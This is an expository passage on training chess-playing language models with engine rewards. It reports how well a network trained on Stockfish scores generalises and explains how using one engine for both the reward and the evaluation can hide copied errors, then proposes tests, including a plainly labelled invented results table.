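| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with the removed features | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Up to 4 rooks and 15 knights against a king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

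The network learned rules that apply beyond its training positions. All four of its illegal moves in the unusual puzzles involved a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its king to capture. It handled the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece correctly, which a network that had only memorised common positions could not have done.

The model's choice of moves is harder to judge. It found Stockfish's first choice almost as often in the unusual puzzles as in ordinary ones, and the 2.8-point difference could be due to chance. Agreement fell much further in the game positions with extra pieces, but many of these have several good moves, and a winning move other than Stockfish's first choice counts as a miss.

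For shuffled starting positions, the network's 22.7% for first choices is better evidence of skill than its 88.8% for the top ten. These positions have at most 20 legal moves, and Mészáros and colleagues report that both Stockfish and the network avoided moving a pawn by one square, which leaves 12. A random choice among those 12 would match the first choice 8% of the time and be in the top ten 83% of the time. With the rooks and knights, the network's results were close to those of a random choice among about 70 moves, which would match the first choice 1.4% of the time and be in the top ten 14% of the time.

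Game results don't penalise a model for choosing a different but equally good move. In a tournament of standard chess, the network finished 214 Elo points above Stockfish at skill level 1, a heavily weakened setting. In Chess960, it finished 24 points below the same setting. Its relative strength fell by roughly 240 points, even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. On Lichess, the network did better than 48.5% of players in fast standard games and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller on Lichess because humans also rely on patterns and memorised openings, but they could not control which opponents the network met.

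In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, and finished last behind five weakened versions of a Stockfish engine adapted to chess variants. It still made legal moves 96% of the time.

These results suggest that the network's knowledge of the rules transfers to new situations better than its strategy does. The results cannot show whether the network copied Stockfish's errors, because Mészáros and colleagues measured move quality with Stockfish 17 and had no comparable network trained on game results. A mistake that the network shared with both Stockfish 17 and the version it learned from would count as a success.

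### When one engine sets the reward and marks the test

An engine's score for a move is the move's true value plus an error, so training on the score rewards moves the engine overrates as well as better moves. Suppose training raises the average score of a model's moves by 0.03, of which 0.02 is real improvement and 0.01 comes from moves the engine overrates. Testing with the same engine would show a gain of 0.03, while testing with a second engine whose errors are independent would show about 0.02.

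This circularity is common in the language-model studies. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* uses an engine's ranking of a move as both the reward and the measure of quality. *VAM* trains on an engine's scores for each move and measures play in full games by average centipawn loss. The models started out very weak, so their large improvements are unlikely to consist mainly of copied errors, but the tests could not have detected such errors.

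Puzzles are not fully independent of the engine either. Stockfish 15 solved more than 99% of the Lichess puzzles that Zahavy and colleagues used. They note that this is unsurprising because Stockfish had verified the solutions.

Average centipawn loss can also hide overfitting to the engine's scale. Suppose two models each face equal positions half the time and positions at +1000 the other half. One loses 100 centipawns per move in the equal positions and none in the won ones, and the other loses 100 only in the won ones. Both average a loss of 50 centipawns per move, but on the Lichess curve the first loses 4.6 percentage points of expected score per move and the second only 0.5. A model trained on centipawn losses could therefore improve its average by playing more accurately in games it was already winning.

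To test for overfitting to the engine's scale, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same Stockfish scores, one converted to expected scores and the other left as centipawn losses. If the centipawn copy had the lower centipawn loss but did no better in games against the other copy, it would have overfitted the scale. Both copies would learn from the same engine judgements, so copied errors could not explain the difference. Using two Stockfish versions with different displayed scales would be a weaker test, because the engine's judgements might also have changed between versions.

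### Checks that do not depend on the same engine

Game results are the most direct check, but they need varied opponents and carefully chosen starting positions. If a copied error loses half a point in one game out of 50, it lowers the average result by 0.01. Under the calculation used earlier for comparing two moves, that difference reaches two standard errors only after 20,000 games per model. If every game starts just before the mistake, the difference is 0.5, and eight games per model are enough. The opponent must be able to hold the fortress, or the test will reward the wrong move.

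Endgame tablebases can prove whether a move turns a win into a draw, but most blocked positions like those in the Penrose set have too many pieces for tablebases to cover. If an engine uses tablebases while it searches, its labels for positions with few pieces would contain few errors for a model to copy.

A different engine can score any position, but its errors may overlap with the first engine's. Stockfish's training data now includes scores from a Leela network, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it used to be. Positions where they disagree are a good place to look for copied errors, as long as something other than the second engine is used to decide which engine is right. If Leela's score were the standard, Stockfish's correct evaluation of Plaskett's Puzzle would count as an error. A tablebase, a proven analysis or a set of games played from the position can be the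 standard instead.

### The test that would settle the question

The decisive experiment would train two copies of a language model that already plays legal, sensible chess, one on game results and the other on engine scores for its moves. Both would use the same starting positions and the same total computation, including the engine's. Researchers would then compare the two on positions the engine misjudges and on similar positions it judges correctly. The table gives invented results that would point to copied engine errors.

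| Model | Chooses the engine's move where it is right | Chooses the engine's move where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 40% |
| Trained on game results | 50% | 25% |
| Trained on engine scores | 60% | 70% |

In this example, both copies improved, but only the one trained on engine scores came to share more of the engine's mistakes. If its figure in the last column had stayed at 40%, it would have improved without copying those mistakes. Games between the two copies would test for overfitting, which would appear as higher engine scores without better game results.

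No language-model study published by early October 2026 appears to have run this test. None of the studies described earlier included the copy trained on game results.

The nearest experiment comes from Zahavy and colleagues, who started half of AlphaZero's self-play games from difficult positions, including the Penrose set, without giving it the solutions. A version of AlphaZero from a short training run had solved 4% of the Penrose set. After training on results from those positions, it solved 96%. Game results can therefore correct these errors when the positions occur in training. The experiment did not include a copy trained on engine scores, so it does not show whether such a copy would have kept the errors.

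The improvement carried over to new positions only when they were close to the training ones. When Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 36 positions and held back 17 variations on the same themes, it solved 15 of the 17, but it solved only 2 of 17 when they held back the original Penrose position and all its variations. A language-model experiment would need to hold back whole families of positions as well as single examples. It would also need more positions, because the standard error of the difference between two models is about nine percentage points with 53 positions and about three with 400.

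The main obstacle is the amount of compute required, especially because a fortress can take a long time to produce a draw. The fifty-move rule requires 100 half-moves without a capture or pawn move. Zahavy and colleagues shortened the wait by starting some games with up to 80 of those half-moves already counted, and AlphaZero then solved the whole Penrose set. The same change would greatly reduce the compute needed for the outcome-reward half of the experiment.

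Researchers could also plant an error in the critic. For example, they could add 0.1 to the score of every move that puts a knight on the edge of the board, then compare the trained model with one that received the unaltered scores. This test would not require a collection of misjudged positions. It would measure how readily a model copies a known error, but not how much Stockfish's real errors harm its play.

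### When a much stronger critic is good enough

Copying every engine error may do a model little harm while the engine is far stronger than the model. In a hypothetical case where a model's own mistakes lose 0.05 in expected score per move and the engine's lose 0.002, copying the engine perfectly would remove 96% of the loss. The language models that Hwang and colleagues trained solved far fewer puzzles than the critic that scored their moves. For such models, missing chess knowledge is a far more urgent problem than copied errors.

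The argument weakens as the model approaches the critic's strength, because the critic's errors then make up more of the remaining loss. Ruoss and colleagues think supervised training on an engine's labels is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than the engine. The model can reach this limit sooner if the trainer saves money on the critic by using a small network or a very short search.

It also fails when the misjudged positions are no longer rare. If a choice like the queen capture arises once in 500 games and loses half a point, the average loss is 0.001 points per game, too little to notice. An opponent who knows the weakness and can steer one game in five towards it raises the average loss to 0.1 points per game, equivalent to about 70 Elo points between otherwise equal players.
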